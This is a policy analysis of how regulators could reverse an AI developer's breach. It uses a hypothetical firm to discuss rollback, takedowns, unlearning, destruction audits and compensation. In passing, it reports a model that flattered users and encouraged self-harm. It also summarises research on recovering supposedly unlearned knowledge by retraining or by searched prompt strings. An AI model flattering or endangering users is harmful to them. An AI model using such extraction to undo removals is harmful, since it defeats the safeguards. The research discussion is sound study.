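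Even so, the authority might not need to destroy everything if the developer saved copies of the weights during training. Veltmar's model passed 10^25 FLOP on about the 29th of its 46 days of training, so a copy from the 28th day would be lawful under the cap. Utsunomiya and colleagues similarly recommend that a developer who used unlawful data return to a copy saved before the data entered training and continue without them. Returning to an earlier copy is simpler for compute breaches, since the excess always comes at the end of training, whereas the newspaper's articles could be spread over the whole run. An earlier copy may need more training before it is useful, and that training would also count towards the cap.

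Measurement errors matter more when the remedy is irreversible. If the true figure could be 30 per cent above or below the authority's estimate, Veltmar's 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.1 × 10^25, which is entirely above the cap. With the same margin, a model estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 could have used as little as 8.4 × 10^24, so its developer might have obeyed the law. The authority could order that developer to take the model out of use and lock the weights away until it had checked the training records. If the records showed that the developer had complied, it could get its model back.

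## What can be undone after release

An authority can make a developer block all access to a model's weights, but this takes the model out of use only if nobody else has a copy. The AI Office could have every user cut off within a day if Veltmar kept its model on its own servers. If the company published the weights six months ago, other people now have copies, and some have probably built new models from them.

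### What an authority might want to restore

To undo a breach, an authority has to decide what to return to its earlier state. Access is the easiest, because the developer of a hosted model can block all requests or replace a bad version with an older one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm after an update in April 2025. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

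A model that has been removed from every website may still be on somebody's disk. If the model was only offered as a hosted service, the developer and its cloud resellers normally hold all the copies of the weights and can delete them. Once the public has downloaded the weights, nobody can delete every copy.

An authority may also want to remove the influence of particular data, such as the newspaper's articles, on Veltmar's model. Veltmar can do this by training a replacement without the articles. Methods that take less compute work only partly, and their results are hard to verify.

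The *competitive lead* that Veltmar gained by releasing early is harder to take away. A payment or a temporary ban on new customers can offset some of it, but Veltmar's staff will keep what they learned from building the model. No order about the model can change *effects already felt in the world*. If a burglar used the model to plan a break-in, a court can award the victim compensation but can't undo the break-in.

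| What to restore | Veltmar's model if hosted | Veltmar's model if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Fully, and quickly | Partly: official downloads stop, but existing copies keep working |
| Possession of the weights | Fully, unless someone has stolen or hidden a copy | Not in general, though known businesses may delete theirs |
| Influence of particular data | Fully by retraining, partly by cheaper methods | The same for a new version, but old copies do not change |
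| Competitive lead | Partly | Partly, and competitors may also have gained from the weights |
| Effects already felt | Not at all, though money can compensate for some | Not at all, and old copies can cause new ones |

### What a takedown achieves

Microsoft has twice tried to take back something it had openly released. In 2024, its researchers published the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded the model before it was deleted and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Veltmar's case would be similar if it had published its weights, since Microsoft also discovered after release that it had skipped a safety test. However, the requirement seems to have been Microsoft's own rather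 than a legal one.

The other case concerned VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into long speech recordings. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page, the company released it on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September because people had used it in ways Microsoft had not intended. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a copy of the model family on Hugging Face, includes the removed code, which the studio took from a version that other users maintain. Microsoft had chosen the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the material, so it would probably struggle to have such copies removed on copyright grounds. An authority that wanted them removed would need its own legal power over the hosting site.

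In a larger removal in 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors. Users had made sexual images without consent with many of these models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". They also built a website where anyone could find the new copy of a deleted model by entering its original name or file hash.

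Civitai had given uploaders short notice, and the effort to save the models intensified when it announced the ban. A fair procedure gives a developer notice so that it can defend itself, but that notice also gives other people time to make copies. With open weights, the AI Office could notify Veltmar and the main hosting sites in confidence, stop downloads while it hears Veltmar's reply, and publish its reasons once the pages are down.

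Hosting sites can use file hashes too. If the AI Office gave Hugging Face the hash of each file in Veltmar's release, the site could find exact copies even if they had been renamed. But it would miss modified versions, whose hashes differ.

Takedowns are still useful against people who won't search very hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removal from the large platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5 per cent of the pages on Hugging Face that hold models or other files account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. An authority could therefore prevent most future downloads by removing a small number of popular pages, but this would not affect anyone who had already saved a model.

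### How fast open models spread

The most popular download pages for a model may not belong to its original developer. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In the following week, the Hugging Face user fdaudens counted more than 550 new models built from DeepSeek's original eight. The new models had 2.5 million downloads, against 540,000 for the originals. If DeepSeek had removed its own pages at the end of that week, it would have removed the source of only about 18 per cent of the downloads. Many of the popular versions were quantised, meaning that their weights were stored with less precision so that the model would run on cheaper machines.

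Modified versions keep appearing long after a release. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research. Users added about 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, six months on sale would produce 33,000 to 38,000 new versions. Veltmar should expect far fewer, because it has only one model, while Alibaba has released more than 460 under the Qwen name. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, Fortune reported in August. With counts that far apart, an authority that wanted to contact everyone who had modified an open model might not know even roughly how many people that was.

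Some of these models are several steps from the original. A hospital supplier might further train Veltmar's model on medical texts, and a second firm might then shrink the result to run on a laptop. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face went to models that had been modified at least twice. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models, using their descriptions and other recorded details. It found that two models made from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, so an investigator who searched only for descriptions similar to that of Veltmar's model could miss many of the model's descendants.

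The size of a large model does little to stop people from keeping it. At two bytes per weight, Veltmar's 200 billion weights take up 400 gigabytes. The weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and would fit on one portable drive. A Hugging Face account called backups has kept copies of other developers' models, including a 685-billion-parameter version of R1.

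Running such a model is harder than storing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the largest open models take expertise to run and modify, so well-resourced groups pose most of the misuse risk. But it warns that developers cannot monitor how people use open models or trace misuse to its source. If someone used a copy of Veltmar's model for a cyberattack, Veltmar would have no record of the requests and no account to close.

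Veltmar could publish a safer version, but it could not make anyone install it. The AI Office would have more success with established businesses that sell products in the EU, because they can be identified and have business to lose. A recall of published weights could therefore realistically reach much of the commercial market, but not private copies.

### Models trained on the outputs

Even when a model is hosted, customers can copy some of its abilities without copying its weights. They can distil Veltmar's model by training a smaller one on millions of its answers. The smaller model will keep working if Veltmar's model is taken offline or deleted.

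How much the original breach affects a distilled model may depend on the answers used to train it. If Veltmar's model had memorised some of the newspaper's articles and reproduced them in the collected answers, the new model could learn them too. But if the customer collected only solutions to algebra problems, the articles probably contributed very little to them. The authority would need to examine the answers the customer actually used, rather than assume that the breach affects every model distilled from Veltmar's.

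Hosting can also make it easier to trace other models trained on the model's answers. Veltmar's request logs may show which customers collected enough answers to train a model, and the AI Office could ask those customers how they used the answers. If Veltmar had published the weights, anyone could have generated the answers privately. In either case, users may have posted answers online, where other developers have since collected them with other web text, and nobody could then identify all the models trained on them.

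Staff know-how is even harder to take back. Veltmar's engineers know which mixture of data worked, which settings made training unstable and how much compute training needs. An authority could order the company to destroy the written results, but it cannot make the engineers forget them, and they may move to a competitor. If the breach had been training above a hard cap, this knowledge could make a second illegal model quicker to build than the first. An authority could monitor Veltmar's future training. Banning engineers from using their general experience would be almost impossible to enforce, and unfair to those who had done nothing wrong.

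### Ways to repair a model

For the model itself, the developer has several options, which differ in how much they really remove.

The quickest remedy is to *return to an earlier checkpoint*, or saved copy of the weights. This works when a developer has exceeded a hard cap on compute, and when the data in question entered the training late. If Veltmar had added the newspaper's archive on day 40 of its 46 days of training, a copy from day 39 would contain nothing from it, and Veltmar would lose only about a seventh of the work. It would also have to repeat any later training that taught the model to follow instructions.

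If Veltmar had mixed the 100,000 articles evenly through its data, the model would have processed a new one about every 40 seconds, and any checkpoint from before the first article would be almost untrained.

*Retraining without the data* is the most thorough option. Veltmar removes the articles, starts again from random weights and discards the old model. This is expensive and takes another 46 days on the same machines. Training would again use almost 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so Veltmar would have to notify the Commission about the new model and evaluate it. Test results for the old model would not be enough, since the two models could behave differently.

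Retraining is much faster if each item of data influences only one separable part of the system. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe a design of this kind, called SISA, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. The developer splits the data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. To remove an item, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it.

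Suppose that Veltmar had split its 13 trillion tokens into 20 equal groups and kept all the newspaper's articles in one of them. Retraining a model of the same size on that group would take

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6.5 × 10^11) = 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is a twentieth of the original compute, or a little over two days on the same machines. But Veltmar would have had to choose this design before training. If it had distributed the articles at random, it would now have to retrain all 20 models. Each model would also have learned from only 5 per cent of the data, so the 20 combined might well perform worse than a single model trained on everything. Running 20 models to answer each question would take about 20 times as much compute.

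An *output filter* blocks certain answers without changing the model. Veltmar could quickly install a filter on its servers that compares answers with the newspaper's archive. This could stop the model from reproducing long passages, but it might miss a close paraphrase. A filter is close to useless as a remedy for published weights because, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who has the model can easily switch it off.

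Machine unlearning is an attempt to change a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without full retraining. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the data to be forgotten, so that the correct next token becomes less likely. Developers usually continue ordinary training on other data at the same time to preserve the model's unrelated abilities. Another method, negative preference optimisation, uses the unwanted text as an example of what the model should avoid. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that most unlearning methods for language models use this kind of further training.

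### How much unlearned knowledge returns

A model that no longer answers a question may still contain the answer. To find out, researchers train the unlearned model a little more and see whether the knowledge comes back. One way to measure this is

share recovered = (score after further training − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

Suppose Veltmar's model originally answered 80 per cent of questions about the newspaper's articles correctly, and 30 per cent after unlearning. If brief training on other texts raised the score to 70 per cent, the model would have recovered 40 of the 50 percentage points it had lost, or 80 per cent of the loss. The tester should give the same training to a model that never saw the articles, to check whether the training itself teaches the answers.

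Research from 2025 and 2026 gives good reason to doubt that current unlearning methods remove much knowledge from a model. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, reports that models can recover supposedly forgotten knowledge after further training on unrelated data. It concludes that methods based on gradient ascent often suppress knowledge without erasing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the recovery as rapid.

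A model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, and researchers can break the variation in these lists into components, a few of which account for most of it. Xiao and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods mainly change these dominant components, which further training easily changes back. Their own method works on the minor components instead, and it resisted recovery substantially better in tests on three datasets. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes the failures of unlearning to sentence structure. If that is right, a user could bring the newspaper's articles back, perhaps unintentionally, by training the model on text with similarly structured sentences.

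Knowledge can also be recovered without further training. In one experiment that *SoK* describes, researchers used a program to search for strings of text that, when added to a question, would make an unlearned model answer it. They recovered 54 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge without access to the model's weights, so keeping a model on the developer's servers is not complete protection. This figure covers only recovery through prompts. The rate after further training depends on the model, the unlearning method and the amount of training. *SoK* also warns that some tests can make successful unlearning look like a failure. If testers directly adjust the numbers that represent the question inside the model, they can make it produce facts that it never learned.

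For a hosted model, unlearning combined with a filter may be enough to stop Veltmar's customers from obtaining the articles in normal use, particularly if Veltmar does not let them train the model further. It is a weak remedy for open weights, because anyone can train them further and copies downloaded before the unlearning would still have all the knowledge.

If Veltmar wants to publish a replacement whose weights lack some dangerous knowledge, it would do better to remove the relevant texts before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents misuse of open models more robustly. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering process that used less than 1 per cent of the compute later used for training. For Veltmar, that share would be under 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. But the process also removed many harmless documents, and a different attempt to filter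 data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

### Why the weights cannot prove unlearning

Suppose that Veltmar says it has removed the articles and hands the new weights to the AI Office. The Office could not check the claim by comparing them with the weights of a model trained without the articles. Thudi and colleagues show that a developer can arrive at the same weights whether or not it trains on a particular item.

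At each training step, the developer takes a small batch of texts, works out how each one would change the weights and applies the average change. Suppose one batch contains a newspaper article that would raise a particular weight by 3 units and a recipe that would lower it by 1. Another batch contains an encyclopaedia entry that would raise the same weight by 2 and a blog post that would leave it unchanged. Either batch would raise the weight by 1, so nobody can tell from the weight which one Veltmar used.

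A real model has billions of weights, so a substitute batch will usually match only approximately. But a verifier has to accept small differences anyway, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different chips. Thudi and colleagues call the substitution "forging" and have demonstrated it on standard models and datasets. They studied models that sort examples into categories, so their results do not show that forging would be practical for a language model with 200 billion weights.

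Forging causes two problems. Veltmar could leave its model unchanged and truthfully say that somebody could have obtained the same weights without the articles. It could also pretend to have retrained by editing its original training log, replacing each batch that contained an article with a matching one that did not. An outsider would find it very hard to invent a complete training log, but Veltmar has a real one and needs to alter only some steps.

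Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can prove unlearning only by showing that it carried out a suitable procedure, under outside scrutiny. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) similarly holds that an unlearning method should come with a certificate that guarantees what it achieves. It treats test results as a useful addition, but not as enough by themselves when privacy is at stake. Membership inference would be a particularly poor test here, because it misses single articles so often that a negative result means little.

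*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that comparisons with a retrained model are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. Such a test could be adequate if the complaint is that the model reveals people's private messages, because the harm is in the outputs. It would not satisfy a publisher that wants to know whether Veltmar built the replacement without using the publisher's articles.

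The retraining has not happened yet, which gives the AI Office an advantage it lacked in the original investigation. It can make Veltmar follow Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training-data protocol from the start, so that the company could not swap batches afterwards without changing the order of the data. Inspectors could also search the new dataset for the articles. They should ask whether it includes text generated by the old model, which might bring some of the articles back through distillation.

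### Destroying every copy

Proving that a developer has destroyed a model is a different problem, because there is nothing left to test. An auditor would begin by listing every place the weights had been, including servers, backups, cloud accounts and employees' machines. The list should also cover checkpoints, quantised versions and versions the developer had trained further. The auditor would check each file's hash before deletion to confirm it was the right one, and obtain written confirmation from the cloud companies. If Veltmar had encrypted the files, destroying the keys would make any forgotten encrypted backups unreadable.

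The audit shows only that Veltmar destroyed the copies the auditor knew about. Inspecting the known machines cannot rule out a copy on a disk stored elsewhere. At ten gigabits per second, somebody could also have transferred all 400 gigabytes to another machine in less than six minutes. Network logs might show the transfer, but Veltmar keeps those logs, and an employee could have made the copy months before the investigation.

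An authority can make a hidden copy riskier to keep and harder to use. It could require a senior executive to personally certify the destruction, with a penalty for a false statement, and protect employees who report a surviving copy. It could also watch what Veltmar sells next. Training a comparable model from scratch would take about 11 million chip-hours on the same kind of chips, so if Veltmar released one with no record of that computation, the AI Office would have good reason to suspect that the company had kept the old weights or distilled them.

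The order should come only after any appeal, because the model may be the best evidence of what Veltmar did and a court cannot restore a deleted model if the company wins. Until then, an independent custodian could hold a sealed copy while Veltmar deletes its own. The order also has to forbid Veltmar from using the model as well as storing it. If the weights were ever public, the company could pass an honest audit and then download them again from someone else's site.

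## Who pays for the reversal

Taking a model out of service or replacing it costs money, and much of the cost can fall on people who broke no rule. Suppose the AI Office stops Veltmar's model for 18 days, the same length of time as the controls on Claude Fable 5, and a court separately orders Veltmar to retrain it without the newspaper's articles. Retraining takes 46 days, so the old model would have to return with a filter until the new one is ready. Every figure in this table is an assumption.

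| Cost | How it arises | Amount | Who bears it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue or lost service | 18 days of a model earning EUR 2 billion a year | EUR 99 million | Veltmar or its customers |
| Retraining | 11 million chip-hours at EUR 2 each | EUR 22 million | Veltmar |
| Migration | 500 downstream developers spend EUR 50,000 each on moving to another model | EUR 25 million | The downstream developers |
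| Lost profits | The same 500 firms lose EUR 40,000 each | EUR 20 million | The downstream developers |
| The authority's work | Staff and outside evaluators | EUR 3 million | Taxpayers |
| Harm to the publisher | The licence Veltmar never bought | EUR 10 million | The publisher |

The total is EUR 179 million. The first row combines lost revenue and lost service because they largely overlap. Customers who pay per request stop paying during the outage, so Veltmar loses that revenue. Customers who prepaid for the year lose 18 days of service unless Veltmar refunds them. The cost to society is probably below EUR 99 million, since Veltmar saves some running costs and some customers buy from its competitors.

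### What the contracts provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, let the company suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes the law forbids it to supply the service, and exclude liability for any loss the suspension causes. For other claims, the terms limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute. If Veltmar used the same terms, a downstream developer that lost EUR 90,000 because of the AI Office's order would probably recover nothing.

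OpenAI's business customers are in a similar position. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an archive of the agreement dated January 2026, quotes clauses that exclude liability for indirect losses and make fees non-refundable except where the law or specific terms provide otherwise. If OpenAI materially reduces the service, a customer can leave on 30 days' notice but has only five business days to decide. Customers with more bargaining power can get better terms. A version for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, adds a proportionate refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they have contracted for.

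The government version also lifts the limits on liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, as did OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, but they apply only as far as the law permits. German law, for example, does not let a company exclude liability in advance for its own intentional wrongdoing. Whether Veltmar lied about its compute could therefore matter to its customers as well as to the AI Office. The customers would still have to show that the false figure breached a duty Veltmar owed to them, not only its duty to the regulator.

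Developers are more generous with indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of a third party's legal claim. Anthropic will defend business customers against claims that their paid use of its service infringes intellectual property, including claims about the training data. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its indemnity to the model's outputs, but not if the customer modified the output or used a beta service. Google Cloud limits its additional indemnity to listed services and, for models offered through its Vertex AI interface, to generally available versions.

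If the newspaper sued a hospital for using Veltmar's model, an indemnity of this kind could pay the hospital's legal costs and damages, but it would not pay for the hospital to move to another model after a court ordered Veltmar to delete the first one. Both versions of OpenAI's agreement also require OpenAI, if an infringement claim is likely, to obtain the right for the customer to continue using the service, or to replace or modify it. If neither is practicable, OpenAI may end the contract and refund prepaid fees for unused services, but the customer still pays for the migration. Anthropic's indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from combining its service with other technology, which most downstream products do.

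### Refunds for consumers

Consumers in the EU have rights that a contract cannot remove. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services, they can generally claim a price reduction or end the contract if a paid service is not what the seller promised. If a subscription costing EUR 20 a month stopped for 18 days, that would justify a reduction of about EUR 12, or less if Veltmar kept its older models available. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* expressly preserve these rights and also allow a proportionate refund within 14 days of purchase. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make payments non-refundable unless the law or the terms provide otherwise, and exclude liability for suspending or discontinuing a service.

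Anthropic offered some refunds when it shut down Fable 5. According to VTC News's *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, the offer covered people who had subscribed or upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that they had to cancel by 20 June. Some American users told VTC News's sources that they had received nothing, while Europeans had more success using their 14-day right to withdraw. These accounts come from online forums, so they do not show how many people Anthropic repaid.

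Refunds for an outage can also fail to cover reduced service afterwards. Before the shutdown, Anthropic had promised free access to Fable 5 on paid plans until 22 June. When the model returned, subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash*.

American consumers may do better by suing over what a company advertised. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge in California narrowed a proposed class action over the usage offered in expensive Claude plans but let it continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading". That case did not involve a regulator's order, but if Veltmar had advertised its model as fully compliant with EU law, its customers could try a similar claim.

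### Product liability and modified models

The EU's revised product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and does not let manufacturers exclude their liability by contract. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A firm that spent EUR 50,000 replacing a medical chatbot's model could not claim under the directive, although a patient injured by the chatbot could.

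The directive also lets a court presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the harm in question. An injured patient might therefore be able to use Veltmar's missing evaluations as evidence. If Veltmar released the model before the cut-off date, the patient would have to rely on the 1985 directive, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software.

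The maker of the chatbot may be liable too. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a firm that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the new directive. They recommend keeping a copy of the original model so that testers can put the same questions to both versions and see which one produces the harmful answer. If a court had made Veltmar destroy every copy, the chatbot's maker could not use this test in its defence. An independent custodian may therefore need to keep a sealed copy after Veltmar's appeal has ended.

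A firm that modifies a model can also take on the original developer's duties under the AI Act. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat this as likely if the firm uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Veltmar's model, the true limit is about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the limit calculated from the declared compute is 2.7 × 10^24. A firm that used 3 × 10^24 would wrongly have concluded that it was over the limit, and might have paid for documentation it did not owe. Few firms would be affected, because that much training takes about two million chip-hours, or EUR 4 million at EUR 2 an hour.

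The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a model modified below the limit. Orrick infers that it is the original developer, unless the firm that modified the model sells it under its own name. It advises developers to make such firms pay for updated disclosures and for any fine they cause. A downstream developer needs the original developer to promise to pay if the original developer's breach takes the model off the market. A large bank might be able to negotiate this, but a small software company probably could not.

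### Compensation for people whose rights were breached

The publisher bears its own loss until it wins a case or reaches a settlement, and even then payment can take a long time. A year after a court gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, the payments were still pending. *Anthropic $1.5B Settlement* (Levine, 2026) reports that publishers and literary agents were claiming part of the money due to authors, who had about 30 days to respond.

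Mondaq's *What You Need To Know About The Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* explains that the deal covers only past infringement. The settlement does not resolve claims about the models' outputs or license future training. If Veltmar paid the publisher EUR 10 million on similar terms, the publisher could still sue over articles the model reproduced.

### How the contract changes the split

Suppose that customers had paid in advance for half of the service they lost, and that Veltmar pays the publisher EUR 10 million in every case. The EUR 179 million then divides as follows, in millions of euros:

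| Who pays | No refunds and no liability | Refunds, but no other compensation | The developer pays everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veltmar | 81.5 | 131 | 179 |
| Its customers | 94.5 | 45 | 0 |
| Taxpayers | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Under the harshest contract, Veltmar pays less than half the cost of reversing its breach. Refunds shift EUR 49.5 million of the cost back to Veltmar. They help downstream developers less, because those developers lose mainly from migration costs and lost profits. A fine would not change the customers' share, because the money would go to the public budget.

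### The case that the developer should pay everything

Veltmar caused the breach and could have avoided it most cheaply. It had the chip records and could have counted the operations correctly for a tiny fraction of EUR 179 million. Its customers could not check its count. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called a party in this position the "cheapest cost avoider", and argued that making it pay gives it a reason to prevent the loss. If Veltmar can pass EUR 94.5 million of costs on to its customers, it has less reason to be careful.

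Veltmar would presumably raise its prices to cover the risk, so customers would in effect be buying cheap insurance from the company that controls it. Full responsibility would cost Veltmar EUR 97.5 million more than the harshest contract. If the chance of such a stop were 2 per cent a year, the expected extra cost would be about EUR 2 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of the model's revenue.

A developer that has to pay for everything may become insolvent. Veltmar could pay, but a start-up with EUR 30 million in assets could not, and its customers would have to share those assets with its other creditors. The customers would then not be fully compensated, even if the rule entitled them to be. Liability beyond the value of its assets would also do little to deter the start-up.

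Some customers knew the risk and could have prepared for it. Suppose that a downstream developer would lose EUR 90,000 if its model were stopped, and that keeping a second model ready would prevent the whole loss but cost EUR 10,000 a year. The backup is worth buying only if the chance of a stop is above 11 per cent a year. A firm facing a 2 per cent risk would be sensible to go without, and should not lose compensation for that. A firm that kept building on the model after the AI Office had announced a likely suspension has a weaker claim. A court could deduct the losses that reasonable precautions would have prevented, and refuse to compensate a customer that knew the declaration was false.

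The rule is hardest to justify for *open-weight developers*, who may earn nothing from copies of their models. If 500 firms had downloaded Veltmar's model for free, full responsibility would make Veltmar pay their EUR 45 million in losses though it had earned nothing from them. A university in the same position would probably stop publishing models. The product liability directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and open-source licences normally disclaim liability. Veltmar might not qualify for the exemption if it published the weights to attract customers to a paid service. Losses may also be smaller with open weights, unless the authority orders a recall and businesses have to give up their copies.

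A sensible compromise is to make a commercial developer refund unused fees whatever caused the stop, and pay reasonable migration costs if its own breach led to the order. Lost profits are harder to predict and prove, so the developer could owe them only if it acted deliberately or with gross negligence. If Veltmar had lied, it would pay for all its customers' losses except those they could reasonably have avoided.

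### Volkswagen's diesel settlement

Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows what a developer might have to pay for a false declaration that a regulator discovers after sale. The company installed software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the car's pollution during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the violation public in September 2015, when hundreds of thousands of the cars were already in use.

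The main American settlement, in 2016, covered about 475,000 cars with 2-litre engines. Owners could sell their car back at its pre-scandal value or, if regulators approved a repair, keep it and have it modified for free. Either way, they also received compensation, usually between $5,100 and $10,000. People who leased a car could end the lease early without a penalty and received a smaller payment.

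Volkswagen set aside up to $10 billion for these owners and lessees. It also agreed to pay $2.7 billion into a trust to reduce pollution and to invest $2 billion in zero-emission vehicles. If it failed to repair or remove at least 85 per cent of the cars, it had to pay more into the trust. A separate settlement gave about $1.2 billion to its roughly 650 American dealers, who had done nothing wrong but had lost much of their business. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2020 that drivers had received more than $9.5 billion, including money from a later settlement over larger engines. More than 86 per cent of those who completed the claims process had chosen to return their cars.

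European owners got much less, although there were far more of them. Volkswagen recalled about 8.5 million cars in the EU, mostly for a free repair without compensation. In Germany, a consumer association's lawsuit led to a settlement of about EUR 830 million in 2020, which paid between EUR 1,350 and roughly EUR 6,250 per car. Germany's highest civil court then held that a buyer could return the car for the purchase price, less a deduction for the distance driven. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than EUR 30 billion worldwide, including fines and legal costs.

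A settlement with Veltmar's customers could offer a similar choice. A downstream developer could wait for the evaluated model and receive a refund for the interruption, or have Veltmar pay for the developer's switch to a competitor. Like Volkswagen's dealers, these firms lost business because of another company's false declaration. A separate payment could compensate the publisher.

The comparison with Volkswagen is less useful for setting the amount of compensation. Volkswagen's cars polluted more than the law allowed and had lost resale value, while Veltmar's model may be safe. A customer of a hosted model also has nothing to sell back. Volkswagen deliberately deceived regulators, but it is still unclear whether Veltmar did. Volkswagen could also afford to pay, which not every AI developer could.

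### Bonds, insurance and compensation funds

Regulators in other industries often make companies arrange in advance to cover the cost of a failure. One way is a *bond*, a deposit or bank guarantee that the regulator can draw on if the company does not meet its obligations. American coal mine operators, for example, have to provide one before they start mining, so that there is money to restore the land if they go bankrupt.

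In Veltmar's case, a bond of EUR 48 million would cover the downstream developers' losses and the AI Office's work. If a bank charged 1 per cent a year for the guarantee, Veltmar would pay EUR 480,000 a year. A start-up would pay a higher rate or fail to get a guarantee, which could leave the market to large companies. The authority should base the bond on revenue or the number of customers, because Veltmar's false declaration would have halved a bond based on training compute.

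With *insurance*, the developer pays a premium and the insurer takes on the risk. At a 2 per cent annual chance of a EUR 48 million loss, the annual premium would be EUR 960,000 plus the insurer's costs and profit. The insurer would want to inspect the developer's records before setting the price, and the inspection might catch an honest mistake. But insurers normally refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing, so the insurance could fail in the worst cases. The law could require insurers to pay the customers first and let them recover the money from the developer afterwards.

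Customers could also insure themselves against an outage, though they would need to check whether the policy covers one ordered by a government. Tech Jack Solutions warned during the Fable 5 shutdown that standard service agreements typically do not cover government-ordered suspensions.

A *compensation fund* collects money from the whole industry and pays victims who cannot get compensation elsewhere. Companies that receive oil by sea finance similar international funds for oil spills, which pay when the shipowner's liability or insurance does not cover the damage. If 30 AI developers each contributed EUR 2 million, they could cover one case the size of Veltmar's. Careful developers would pay for careless ones, so the fund should pay only after the developer's own money, bond and insurance have run out, and should reclaim what it can. A fund is probably the best option for people harmed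 by open weights whose developer has no money.

Supervision could be funded separately. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. The AI Act has no equivalent for developers of general-purpose models, so taxpayers will bear the AI Office's EUR 3 million cost unless the law changes.

### When the order was unlawful

A court might later find that the AI Office had no right to stop Veltmar's model. By then the 18-day stop would have cost up to EUR 144 million in lost revenue, migration and lost profits. The EU must compensate for damage its institutions cause unlawfully, but the claimant has to prove that there was a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals and that the breach directly caused actual damage.

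This test is hard to meet. The EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decision to block UPS from buying TNT, a rival delivery company, but in 2022 it rejected UPS's claim for about EUR 1.7 billion in damages. Veltmar could win its case against the order and still receive nothing for the lost sales. In the United States, federal agencies have broad protection against claims over discretionary decisions, so Anthropic would probably have struggled to recover its losses even if a court had found the Fable 5 order unlawful.

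Anthropic's commercial terms allow the company to suspend service if it reasonably believes that the law requires it, even if a court later disagrees. Veltmar's customers could therefore also bear the cost of a mistake by the AI Office.

A private claimant risks more. If the newspaper obtained a temporary order against the model and then lost its copyright case, EU law would allow the court to order the newspaper to compensate Veltmar. A publisher that is seeking EUR 10 million but could owe EUR 99 million has a strong reason to ask for a filter instead of a complete stop.

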